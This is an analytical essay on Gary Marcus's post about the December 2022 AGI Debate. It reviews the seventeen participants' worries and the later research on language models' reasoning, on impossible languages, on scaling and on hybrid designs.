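# Gary Marcus's "An Epic AI Debate" (2022) and the AGI Debate It Reports

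## The post and the debate behind it

*An epic AI Debate* (2022) is a short post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, about what worried seventeen people, including himself, who work on artificial intelligence or think about its effects. The other sixteen had spoken on 23 December 2022 at the AGI Debate, an online event that Marcus organised with Vincent Boucher, the president of Montreal.AI. Marcus gave most of them a sentence or two. The post's full title includes his conclusion that "everyone should be at least a little bit worried about AI".

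Marcus published the post in his Substack newsletter the week after the debate. He writes that the debate, held on Friday 23 December, took place "last week", which suggests a publication date between 26 December and 1 January. The post appeared no later than 2 January, because Bill Benzon had quoted it by then in *AI DEBATE 3* (2023) on his blog, New Savanna.

### Three weeks after ChatGPT

OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. The host of Global Player's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution*, a podcast interview with Marcus, called it "an internet sensation". The moderators of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because people could produce so many so easily, according to Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*.

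ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is a type of neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strengths of the connections. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It picks up statistical regularities in that text and writes by making one prediction after another. Nothing in this process checks whether a fluent sentence is true, and much of the argument that December started from this problem.

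Scaling means improving such a model by giving it more training data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more computing power, without changing its basic design. Marcus recalled in *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, slides adapted from his talk at the debate, that "Scale is all you need" had become a slogan by the spring of 2022. People already disagreed about how far scaling could go. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions of OpenAI's GPT models no longer had most of the flaws Marcus had listed, and predicted the same for the image generator DALL-E. Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

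Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and any forecast depends on which one is used. In *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don’t assume it will lead to AGI* (2022), the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn took it to mean AI that performs most economically useful tasks at least as well as people. Jeff Clune, one of the speakers at the debate, set the threshold at more than half of economically valuable human work. A system could meet either definition and still fail at things that most adults find easy.

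Marcus was a known critic of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, well before ChatGPT. He had founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and written *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Kahn wrote in early November that Marcus had spent much of the past decade on the limits of deep learning and advocated hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. On 29 November, the evening before ChatGPT came out, Marcus was due to lecture on whether language models were an adequate basis for AGI, according to the listing for Rutgers' *Toward a Foundation for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2022). Two weeks later, in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022), he warned of a threat to "the fabric of society". The post was consistent with these earlier views, and for the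 first time he could present sixteen other people's worries alongside his own.

### From a duel to five panels

The series began on 23 December 2019, when Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning. Boucher moderated the debate at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. A year later, Marcus told an audience, as Synced reported, that the question had been whether big data and deep learning alone were enough to reach AGI. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, found that the two men shared common ground on hybrid systems and differed mainly over terminology and the history of the various methods.

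Marcus became the moderator for the second event, on 23 December 2020, and the format changed to three panels with sixteen panellists in total. They included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. Marcus explained the range of panellists by adapting a proverb, saying it would take a village to raise an AI that was ethical, robust and trustworthy.

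There was no event in 2021. The organisers number the 2022 one the third, and its official title is "AI Debate 3: The AGI Debate", though anyone who counts only the panel events would call it the second. In the organisers' programme, *AI DEBATE 3*, Boucher and Marcus list sixteen speakers, with Marcus as moderator, and five panels:

- Cognition and neuroscience
- Common sense
- Architecture
- Ethics and morality
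- AI: policy and net contribution

An early notice on Montreal.AI's series page, *AI DEBATE 3*, scheduled two and a half hours for the event, but Marcus says it lasted three and a half. It was a debate only in a loose sense, since most of the time went to short prepared talks, with questions and exchanges between them.

### Seventeen worries

Marcus opens the post with three of his best-known guests: the linguist Noam Chomsky, the Chinese AI researcher and investor Kai-Fu Lee, and Yejin Choi, who had just won a MacArthur fellowship. He writes that all the guests are worried about the near-term future of AI, and that the most worrisome thing of all is that "they are all worried about different things". A list of those worries follows and makes up most of the post.

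| Person | Role in December 2022 | Worry, or nearest thing to one |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Chomsky | Linguist | AI may reveal nothing about the human mind |
| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor, New York University | Reasoning, abstraction, compositionality and factuality remain unsolved |
| Konrad Kording | Computational neuroscientist, University of Pennsylvania | Machines still reason poorly about cause and effect |
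| Dileep George | Researcher, DeepMind | Scaling alone will not reach general intelligence |
| David Ferrucci | Chief executive, Elemental Cognition; former head of IBM's Watson project | Current systems lack reasoning and structured knowledge |
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher, OpenCog Hyperon project | One popular approach crowds out the others |
| Yejin Choi | Professor, University of Washington; Allen Institute for AI | Too little progress on common sense |
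| Artur d'Avila Garcez | Professor, City, University of London | AI urgently needs symbolic methods |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Scientific director, Swiss AI Lab IDSIA | Least worried; wants more work on meta-learning |
| Jeff Clune | Associate professor, University of British Columbia; Vector Institute | Bad actors could misuse AGI |
| Michelle Rempel Garner | Member of the Canadian Parliament | Politicians may be unprepared and too partisan |
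| Sara Hooker | Head of the research lab Cohere For AI | Popular methods may be an accident of hardware |
| Francesca Rossi | IBM Fellow; president of the AI society AAAI | Current methods may not produce ethical behaviour |
| Anja Kaspersen | Senior fellow, Carnegie Council | Power in AI may entrench bad paths |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Economist, Stanford University | Misaligned incentives may prevent a just society |
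| Kai-Fu Lee | AI researcher; head of Sinovation Ventures | Floods of misinformation and harmful targeted advertising |
| Angela Sheffield | Senior director of AI, Raft | How to regulate AI that is not general |

In Marcus's entry, compositionality is how people build the meaning of a sentence from its parts and their arrangement. In Schmidhuber's entry, meta-learning is learning how to learn, so that a system finds its own learning methods.

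After the list, Marcus writes that none of the speakers thought current AI was anything like AGI. Schmidhuber and Clune were "notably more optimistic" than the rest about current techniques, and the discussion grew heated when they said so. Virtually everyone expected things to get wild, and not always in good ways. Marcus ends by urging readers to watch the whole recording, which he calls a time capsule of 2022.

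### How good a summary is it?

The central claim, that nobody on the programme mistook current AI for AGI, fits the other accounts of the evening. It is a modest claim, because people who agree that AGI has not arrived can still disagree widely about when it will. Marcus writes that Clune "thought we might get there, by 2030". Clune gave a 30% chance by 2030, under the definition above, according to the ZDNet passages in New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022). Marcus's "might" is consistent with that forecast, but the post omits that Clune thought AGI would probably not arrive by 2030, and that the definition required it to do only a little over half of paid work.

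The trouble with the post is that Marcus uses "worried" for two different kinds of concern. Kording doubts that current methods for causal reasoning are adequate, which is a judgement about research. Lee fears that an avalanche of misinformation will harm the public. By a rough count, nine of the seventeen entries are only about method, five are about society or government, and three (Choi's, Clune's and Rossi's) are about both. The post mixes these subjects, whereas the debate's programme kept them roughly apart, with three panels on minds and machines followed by two on ethics and policy.

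Marcus holds both worries at once. Systems that write fluently but get things wrong disappoint cognitive scientists, and propagandists can use them. He also had a reason to worry about the choice of research method. He had told Kahn that billions of dollars and a great deal of talent were going into pure deep learning when they might have gone into the study of human cognition. Still, different evidence bears on each worry. A breakthrough in machine reasoning would relieve most of the people in the top half of the table, but it could easily make things worse for those in the bottom half.

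Chomsky fits the opening claim least well. He complains that we learn nothing about language or thought from language models, which would be just as true of a harmless model. He had told Kahn in November that he objected to people using such systems no more than to their clearing a street with a snowplough. It is a stretch to call this a worry about the near-term future of AI. Schmidhuber hardly counts as worried either, as Marcus more or less admits.

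Some of the speakers share the same concerns. Marcus notes that George, like Chomsky and Marcus himself, wanted more attention to human intelligence, that Ferrucci shared his liking for hybrid systems, and that Lee shared his fear of misinformation. D'Avila Garcez also supports hybrid systems.

Marcus's brief summaries also omit some of what the speakers said. D'Avila Garcez appears in the post only as an advocate of symbolic methods. John Stevenson, a communications officer at d'Avila Garcez's university, reports in *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate* (2023) that d'Avila Garcez also spoke about attacks on democracy in his native Brazil and about disinformation that current AI could fuel. Those remarks would also place him among the speakers worried about society.

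Some of the slips are minor. Marcus quotes Ferrucci as calling current systems "ultimately unsatisfied", where the ZDNet report has "ultimately unsatisfying". He quotes Choi as calling common sense the "dark matter of AI", but her phrase in the report by the technology site VentureBeat is "the dark matter of language and intelligence", which covers people as well as machines. He credits Goertzel with co-coining the term AGI. IBM says that Goertzel popularised it in a 2007 book, at the suggestion of the DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, so "co-coined" may be slightly too strong. Marcus also misspells Hooker's and Brynjolfsson's names and reverses the two parts of Rempel Garner's surname. Quotations from the post are worth checking against the reports.

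### Who was in the room

Marcus recommends the debate to anyone who wants to know what "a large cross section of the field's leaders" was thinking. The speakers were distinguished and came from an unusually wide range of professions, but it isn't clear that they were a cross section. Marcus and Boucher organised the event, and in the programme they describe the speakers as among the world's most distinguished experts on AGI without saying how they chose them.

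Several of the speakers had earlier ties to Marcus or the series. Choi and Rossi had spoken at the 2020 event. According to the announcement of that event in Futurium's *Moving AI Forward*, Chomsky had praised *Rebooting AI*. He had also appeared with Marcus, by video link, at a conference in Lisbon seven weeks before the debate. Kaspersen had interviewed Marcus for the Carnegie Council podcast *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). These ties are not improper, since organisers invite people they know, but they make it less surprising that so many of the speakers shared Marcus's doubts.

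The gaps in the programme are easier to see in hindsight. Nobody came from OpenAI, whose chatbot was the news of the month. Bengio did not return, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton, was also absent. LeCun and Marcus had once been friends and had debated amicably in 2017, but by this time most people thought of them as "matter and anti-matter", according to *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, a piece in Marcus's newsletter. None of the speakers worked mainly on the danger of AI systems escaping human control, a subject that would be hard to leave out today. Neither the programme nor the post records who, if anyone, turned down an invitation.

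The organisers did not pick the panel only for agreement. They invited Clune and Schmidhuber, who disagreed with the moderator on the main question of the evening, and gave Clune a second talk. But the presence of two optimists among sixteen guests doesn't show the balance of opinion in the field. Measuring that requires a survey, and in August 2022 the research group AI Impacts (2022) had already published first findings from a large survey of machine-learning researchers.

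## What the speakers said language models lacked

Noam Chomsky, who spoke first at the debate, granted that deep learning produces useful tools, such as automatic transcription. But he complained that we learn nothing from it about language or thought, because current systems, as VentureBeat quoted him, "make no distinction between possible and impossible languages". Researchers have since tested that claim in many experiments. The speakers who followed him had more practical complaints about reasoning, common sense and the limits of scaling.

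### Chomsky's argument

The argument starts with the fact that children learn whatever language the people around them speak. These languages differ a great deal, but linguists in Chomsky's tradition think they all fall within a narrow range, because people are born with a capacity, which Chomsky calls universal grammar, that can acquire only certain kinds of language. A language outside that range is "impossible" because no child would pick it up in the ordinary way, though an adult might still work out its rules as a puzzle.

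Rules that count words are the usual example. Hunter (2024) goes through the standard case in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, a reply to an experiment described below. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", the word to move is the sixth. The rule that works for every sentence is to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which refers to phrases rather than word positions. Hunter writes that human languages are full of such rules, while a pattern that follows a counting rule and has no description in terms of phrases is unheard of.

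If a language model learns a counting language as readily as English, it must lack whatever restricts people. We then learn little from its success with English about how people learn the language, since the model would have succeeded with almost anything. Chomsky predicted that improving the systems would deepen the failure, because they would "do even better with impossible languages".

Chomsky had little evidence for his claim about machines. Bill Benzon asked at the time, in *AI DEBATE 3*, whether anyone knew that current systems could learn any language at all. When Chomsky repeated the claim in a New York Times essay in March 2023, he and his two co-authors linked to a single experiment, from 2020. In that experiment, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind ChatGPT, easily learned to match verbs to their subjects in partly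 reversed sentences.

### Testing the premise

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first large test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made a dozen altered versions of English and trained fresh copies of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on each. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Others reversed the words or shuffled them by a fixed scheme that depended on the sentence's length. The subtlest replaced the verb's ending with a marker four words later, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the control version, the marker came right after the verb.

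They measured learning by perplexity. A model gives each possible next word a probability p, and the surprisal of the word that comes next is −log₂ p. A word with a probability of one in eight therefore has a surprisal of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

The control versions had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest, but the reversed and counting versions came close to their controls. Kallini and colleagues therefore examined the counting rule more closely and found that GPT-2 predicted the marker better when it directly followed the verb. They also swapped parts of the network's internal state between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see which parts controlled the marker. GPT-2 reached the same solution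 in every version, but sooner in the control. Kallini and colleagues concluded that Chomsky's claim was wrong, at least for this model.

Hunter objected that the extra difficulty in the counting version might come from distance, because the marker is separated from the verb there but next to it in the control. A fair test would compare "four words later" with a position that depends on phrases, such as the end of the verb's object. This objection seems right, and it greatly weakens the most interesting result.

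Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, raised a different objection, that the versions that were hard for GPT-2 to learn would be hard for any learner, because they were random or amounted to a separate scrambled language for each sentence length. They also wrote that only two of the impossible languages had proved harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who co-authored the original experiment, replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that all of them had. The differences do all run in that direction, but Bowers and Mitchell are right that several were small.

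Results from other languages are mixed. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 on matching translations in twelve languages. In eleven of them, the real language had a lower perplexity than all its shuffled or reversed versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate real languages from altered ones when compared across languages, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in blocks of three words. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that models learned natural and impossible languages differently.

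Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found almost no sign that GPT-2 learns real languages better than altered ones. They used Wikipedia text in nine languages and altered each in six ways. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). For seven of the nine languages, it did at least as well on a complete reversal. Ziv and colleagues admit that they split text into units differently and used different training settings, either of which could have affected the result, but they argue that a real bias should not depend on such choices. This is a good argument against treating GPT-2 as a stand-in for a child, since universal grammar is supposed to be a barrier that no change of settings would remove.

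If GPT-2 has a bias, it may have little to do with grammar. Kallini and colleagues suspected that it is biased towards languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial languages of six symbols, in which the nearest symbols (up to eight) gave no information about the next one. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all of them, but it took longer when the useful symbols were further away.

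Chomsky's forecast about better systems has been fairly accurate. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with much larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered version of English than for its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
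|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

The counting rule barely handicaps the largest model. Jia and colleagues attribute this to scale, which they think lets a model rely more on meaning and less on word order. The results only partly support this explanation. Most of the drop in the handicap comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and then little changes until 14 billion parameters. Alibaba had also trained every Qwen model on some 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before Jia and colleagues trained it further on altered English. A model that already knows English can treat the altered version as a code rather than learn it as a first language.

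There is also some doubt about surprisal as a measure. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) gave eight models sentences that were wrong in different ways. "A glass of water cold" breaks a rule of English grammar, while "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical nonsense. The nonsense raised surprisal more, so high surprisal alone does not show that a model has detected bad grammar. The objection has less force against the training experiments, which compare the same sentences in a different order.

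GPT-2 does distinguish between some possible and impossible languages, but weakly, and perhaps for reasons unrelated to phrases. Futrell and Mahowald think such models can still teach us about human language, because a learner need not share all our limits to be informative. They point out that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Chomsky's defenders can answer that those people were solving a puzzle with other parts of the mind, but if so, ease of learning is a poor test for people as well. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose experimenting on the models by changing their design, for instance by limiting their memory, to see whether their preferences come to resemble ours. This position is more modest than saying that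 language models explain language, and it seems to me better supported.

### Marcus's four gaps

Gary Marcus spoke next. He cared more about what the models could not do than about what they reveal about people, and he named four things he says "we ought to expect from any intelligent machine": reasoning, abstraction, compositionality and factuality.

Reasoning is drawing conclusions that follow from what one already knows. For example, if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, then Ann is older than Carl. Speakers at the debate showed language models making serious errors on simple logical problems like this and failing to sort sentences by length.

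The record has changed most on reasoning. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute is about credit and does not affect the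 proof's validity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. These results show that AI systems can reason through hard problems, though they may still make mistakes on easy ones.

Abstraction means finding the general rule behind particular cases and applying it to new ones. Forming questions in English is an example. A learner who has met only short questions could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, and would then go wrong on "The dog that will chase the cat will bark". Futrell and Mahowald describe recurrent networks that learned a shortcut of this kind in 2018. In 2025 other researchers trained models on the same data with a different objective, and these learned the correct rule, which depends on phrases. A harder case is the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's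 model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. That suggests the search was guided by some general idea of where to look.

Compositionality is why "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" mean different things despite using the same words. Leivada and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models tended to give the sensible sentence in such pairs a higher probability. The models were less consistent with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but only one is likely. Critics of language models invented the word "glart", meaning both an alien creature and the act of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts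 glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald say they were unsure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics intended, and added that the answer would change if the verb took its subject and object the other way round. One prompt proves little, as Futrell and Mahowald say, but it is no longer easy to write a sentence that exposes a gap in models' compositionality.

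Factuality means keeping to what is true. Marcus said the models failed at it because they maintain no picture of the world against which to check a sentence. For example, a chatbot may give the wrong date for an election as confidently as the right one. Chatbots still make such errors. In October 2026, 14% of the answers that seven chatbots gave about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Mathematics is a poor guide to factuality in general, because a proof checker catches false steps before anyone relies on them, and most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such checker.

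### Common sense, causes and airships

Yejin Choi worried that language models lacked common sense, which she called "the unspoken rules of how the world works". She compared it to dark matter, which physicists cannot see directly but need in order to explain what they do see. Common sense is easy for people, but she gave three reasons why it is hard for machines: people rarely state the obvious, so it is scarce in text; every rule has endless exceptions; and there is often no single true answer to learn.

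The nonsense about cold laptops counts somewhat against Choi, since models that react so strongly to it have plainly learned much that people seldom state. But her point concerned rare cases more than typical ones. She expected "increasingly amazing performances" from AI, but also expected it to keep making mistakes in unusual situations, whose number and variety nobody knew. This claim is hard to test because a benchmark contains only the cases its makers thought of, and a model can pass all of them and still fail on others.

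Dileep George argued that people acquire common sense through their senses and movements, and store it in the same parts of the mind that perceive and act. A person who is asked what happens when someone tips a full cup imagines the scene to find the answer. On this view, language "controls the simulation", and a system trained only on text would have the language but no ability to simulate the scene.

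Konrad Kording thought that machines lacked an understanding of cause and effect. A system that only observes will learn to link a falling barometer with the storm that follows. To discover that the barometer does not cause the storm, someone has to push the needle down and see that the weather stays fine. Kording said people are bad detectives but good at disturbing things to see what follows, and he described doing this to a microchip, one transistor at a time. (Kallini and colleagues used the same method when they swapped parts of GPT-2's internal state.) The proofs of 2026 do little to address his concern, because a proof has no hidden causes to discover. AI agents that write software can at least change a line of code, run the program and look at the result. It is much less clear how well that skill carries over to medicine or economics, where experiments are slow and many things change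 at once.

George also compared large language models to airships. The first aeroplane flew in 1903, and one first crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. People were still building bigger airships eighteen years later, in 1937, when the Hindenburg, a giant German airship, burned. In his analogy, large language models are impressive and still growing, but making them bigger will not turn them into the better technology, just as making an airship bigger does not turn it into an aeroplane.

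The airship comparison is a good warning against judging a technology by its size, but it doesn't show which technology is the dead end. We know the airship was one because we know what happened later. In 2022 nobody could point to a rival approach to AI that had already proved itself, and four years later the descendants of the language models are setting the records.

### Did each new model have fewer flaws?

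Jeff Clune argued the opposite case, asking the panel whether they agreed that ChatGPT had fewer of these flaws than GPT-3, and GPT-3 fewer than GPT-2 and GPT-1. If so, he said in the passage that New Savanna quotes, "the same playbook, just scaled up" had solved them, and he asked why anyone should stop now and add more structure.

George accepted that scaling would bring more impressive results, but denied that the flaws were fewer. He said that many algorithms improve with size, and that what matters is how much each increase improves them. Choi answered that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 but was better trained, with a great deal of human feedback. OpenAI was rumoured to have spent over $10 million on that feedback. Marcus warned against settling too early on an answer that seems to work but turns out to be wrong.

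Clune was right on the facts and George was wrong. A leading model today would not make the errors that speakers displayed that evening, and successors of systems that made mistakes in simple logic now settle famous problems. Choi's reply has held up better. She pointed out that the latest gain came from a change in training, with no increase in size, and the same doubt about scale applies to the results of 2026. Having ten thousand agents work on a proof that a computer then checks is very different from having one network predict the next word. Clune could call this the same approach with additions, while Marcus could call the proof checker part of the hybrid system he had asked for. It is unclear who is right, because no one has run an experiment that changes only scale.

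In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is an easy and reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass its tests. A developer can then let a model try a million times and reward the successes. Marcus's first gap mostly involves verifiable tasks, which helps explain why it closed so quickly. Choi's dark matter involves open-ended ones. If there is often no agreed answer about what common sense requires, developers can't check a model's attempts automatically, and progress has to wait for people to judge them.

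## How to build general intelligence, and whether its values can be learned

Nearly everyone at the AGI Debate agreed that language models lacked something, but they disagreed about how to add it. Some speakers wanted people to design separate parts for knowledge and reasoning, while others wanted machines to learn almost everything, including how to learn. The ethics panel split the same way, with Jeff Clune and Francesca Rossi giving opposite answers when asked whether to build values into AI.

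### Designs with separate parts

David Ferrucci complained that GPT-3 gave answers without the reasons behind them. According to VentureBeat, his company, Elemental Cognition, was building a system that works in three stages. Machine-learning models generate hypotheses about what they observe, a store of explicit knowledge ranks the hypotheses, and an automated reasoner works through the best ones. If the question were why a houseplant has wilted, the models might generate three hypotheses: too little water, too much sun or the colour of the pot. The knowledge store would rank the pot's colour last, and the reasoner would work out what else should be true if the plant needs water, such as that the soil is dry. Anyone can read the steps afterwards and find the one that went wrong. The drawback is the human labour needed to help the system build its model of causes.

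Rossi's design, SOFAI (short for "slow and fast AI"), borrows Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Its fast solvers use machine learning, while its slow solvers are more symbolic and need more computing. A third module, which Rossi calls metacognitive, decides which solver gets each problem. If a fast solver can't handle an unfamiliar situation, the module passes it to a slow one, and the fast solver then trains on the result. Similarly, a learner driver thinks about every gear change at first and later changes gear without noticing.

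The difficult part of SOFAI is the module that chooses. It has to detect when a quick answer is likely to be wrong, which takes much of the judgement the whole system is meant to provide. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* He said hybrid systems need a "conductor" to coordinate their parts, and that a conductor able to work in any field "would be AGI for me".

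Artur d'Avila Garcez argued for hybrids on practical grounds. According to Stevenson, he wanted AI that needs less data and energy, that people can check for bias, and that can explain itself and so be held to account. There is now some evidence that hybrids can need less data and energy. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trains robots, told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about how objects are arranged. Her system, which recognises the objects with a network and reasons about them with a symbolic program, needs a tenth as many examples. With a hundredth as many, it still gets 92% right. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus described a hybrid that used almost a hundred times less energy than its rival. But he conceded that its makers had built it for one purpose, and that a general system would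 have to work out what each occasion required.

Symbolic systems have usually failed at generality. The Cyc project began in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, such as "people love their children", and now has more than 25 million. But some people do not love their children, which illustrates the problem of exceptions that Yejin Choi had raised. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Ferrucci's design avoids some of this trouble by using a network to propose ideas, but its knowledge store still has to rank them correctly.

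### Letting machines find the design

Jürgen Schmidhuber said that researchers had already solved much of what the panel was discussing, at least in principle. For example, systems from the 1980s and 1990s had a separate network that predicted the consequences of an action, so the machine could simulate the action before taking it. When Rossi asked why current systems still lacked such abilities, he said the reason was mostly the cost of computing, which keeps falling. He was most interested in meta-learning, with a different method for each kind of problem. He also wanted machines to choose their own experiments, as scientists do, because experience in the real world is scarce and a robot can't crash a million times to learn to walk.

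His view is hard to refute because if an old idea fails, it could be that computers are still not cheap enough for it to work. Much more computing power has brought enormous gains since 2022, which favours his view. But developers also changed how they train and use the models, so cost was not the only obstacle.

Clune had a more detailed plan. He said that most researchers were following a "manual path", on which they identify the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then face the enormous task of fitting them together. He proposed what he calls AI-generating algorithms instead. An outer loop tries many possible AI systems and keeps the promising ones, until it produces one that is general and learns quickly. He has described three pillars of the approach since 2019:

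- learning the architecture, meaning how the parts of the system connect
- learning the algorithm by which the system learns
- generating the environments and data it learns from

He considers the third the most important. A system that has mastered every task it is given has nothing left to learn, so the loop must keep generating harder ones.

Clune's evidence that this can work is evolution, a "very expensive and inefficient algorithm" that produced the human mind. Evolution shows that a blind search can succeed, but not that people have the resources to run one, since it had billions of years and a planet. At the debate Clune added a fourth pillar, using human data, which makes the search more practical. OpenAI had greatly sped up a system's progress at Minecraft by first training it on videos of people playing. The addition is sensible, but it moves the plan some way from Clune's wish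 to start from "very simple beginnings", because human data contains the results of thousands of years of discovery.

Parts of the plan have since become ordinary practice. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closest to Clune's outer loop. Its language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google has used it to speed up the training of its Gemini models. But people still write the tests and choose what AlphaEvolve should improve, while Clune wanted the loop to do both.

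### One approach, one kind of chip

Ben Goertzel thought AGI could be built in several ways, but that the field was concentrating on one that would not work. Researchers could instead simulate a brain in detail, build a complex self-organising system quite unlike a brain, or build a hybrid system around a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, that can rewrite itself while it controls a robot or other agent. His OpenCog Hyperon project is exploring the third approach. He also said that adding a fact-checker to a model like GPT-3 would remove some of its nonsense but would not let it generalise as people do. He seems to have underrated checking, since models that worked with proof checkers found new mathematical results in 2026.

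Sara Hooker's paper *The Hardware Lottery* explained the crowding by arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips, whatever its merits. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers developed the essential methods between the 1960s and the 1980s, but these became dominant only some three decades later, thanks to graphics processors. Engineers had designed these chips for video games, which, like neural networks, need many simple calculations at once. Hooker called this "a happy coincidence". Companies then designed more specialised chips around the winning idea, which made every other idea comparatively expensive to try. As a remedy, Hooker proposed reducing "the cost of different hardware-software-algorithm combinations", in a passage quoted by New Savanna.

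Her argument complicates a popular case against hybrids. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that systems full of human insight keep losing to general methods that exploit more computing power. He told Nature in 2025, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". But different methods need different hardware. If chipmakers had spent thirty years on hardware for logical search, symbolic methods might have a better record. The same article mentions that hybrids may need new chips to run efficiently. Nobody can know what would have happened, so the hardware lottery is better as a reason to keep funding unfashionable ideas than as evidence that any one of them would have won.

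### Is a model with a proof checker a hybrid?

Marcus now says he was right about hybrids. His main evidence in 2026 was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. After its source code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* about a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it nested if–then rules with 486 branch points. He argued that this is classical symbolic AI and that it explains why Claude Code is so good. He counts any model that runs code as a hybrid, because the code does an important part of the work.

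This definition of a hybrid is too broad, because all ordinary software contains if–then rules. The software around the first ChatGPT contained them too, so by this definition ChatGPT was already a hybrid when Marcus was criticising it. The leaked file also cannot show why Claude Code works well. To find out, someone would have to put an old model inside the new program and a new model inside an old program, and see which change mattered more.

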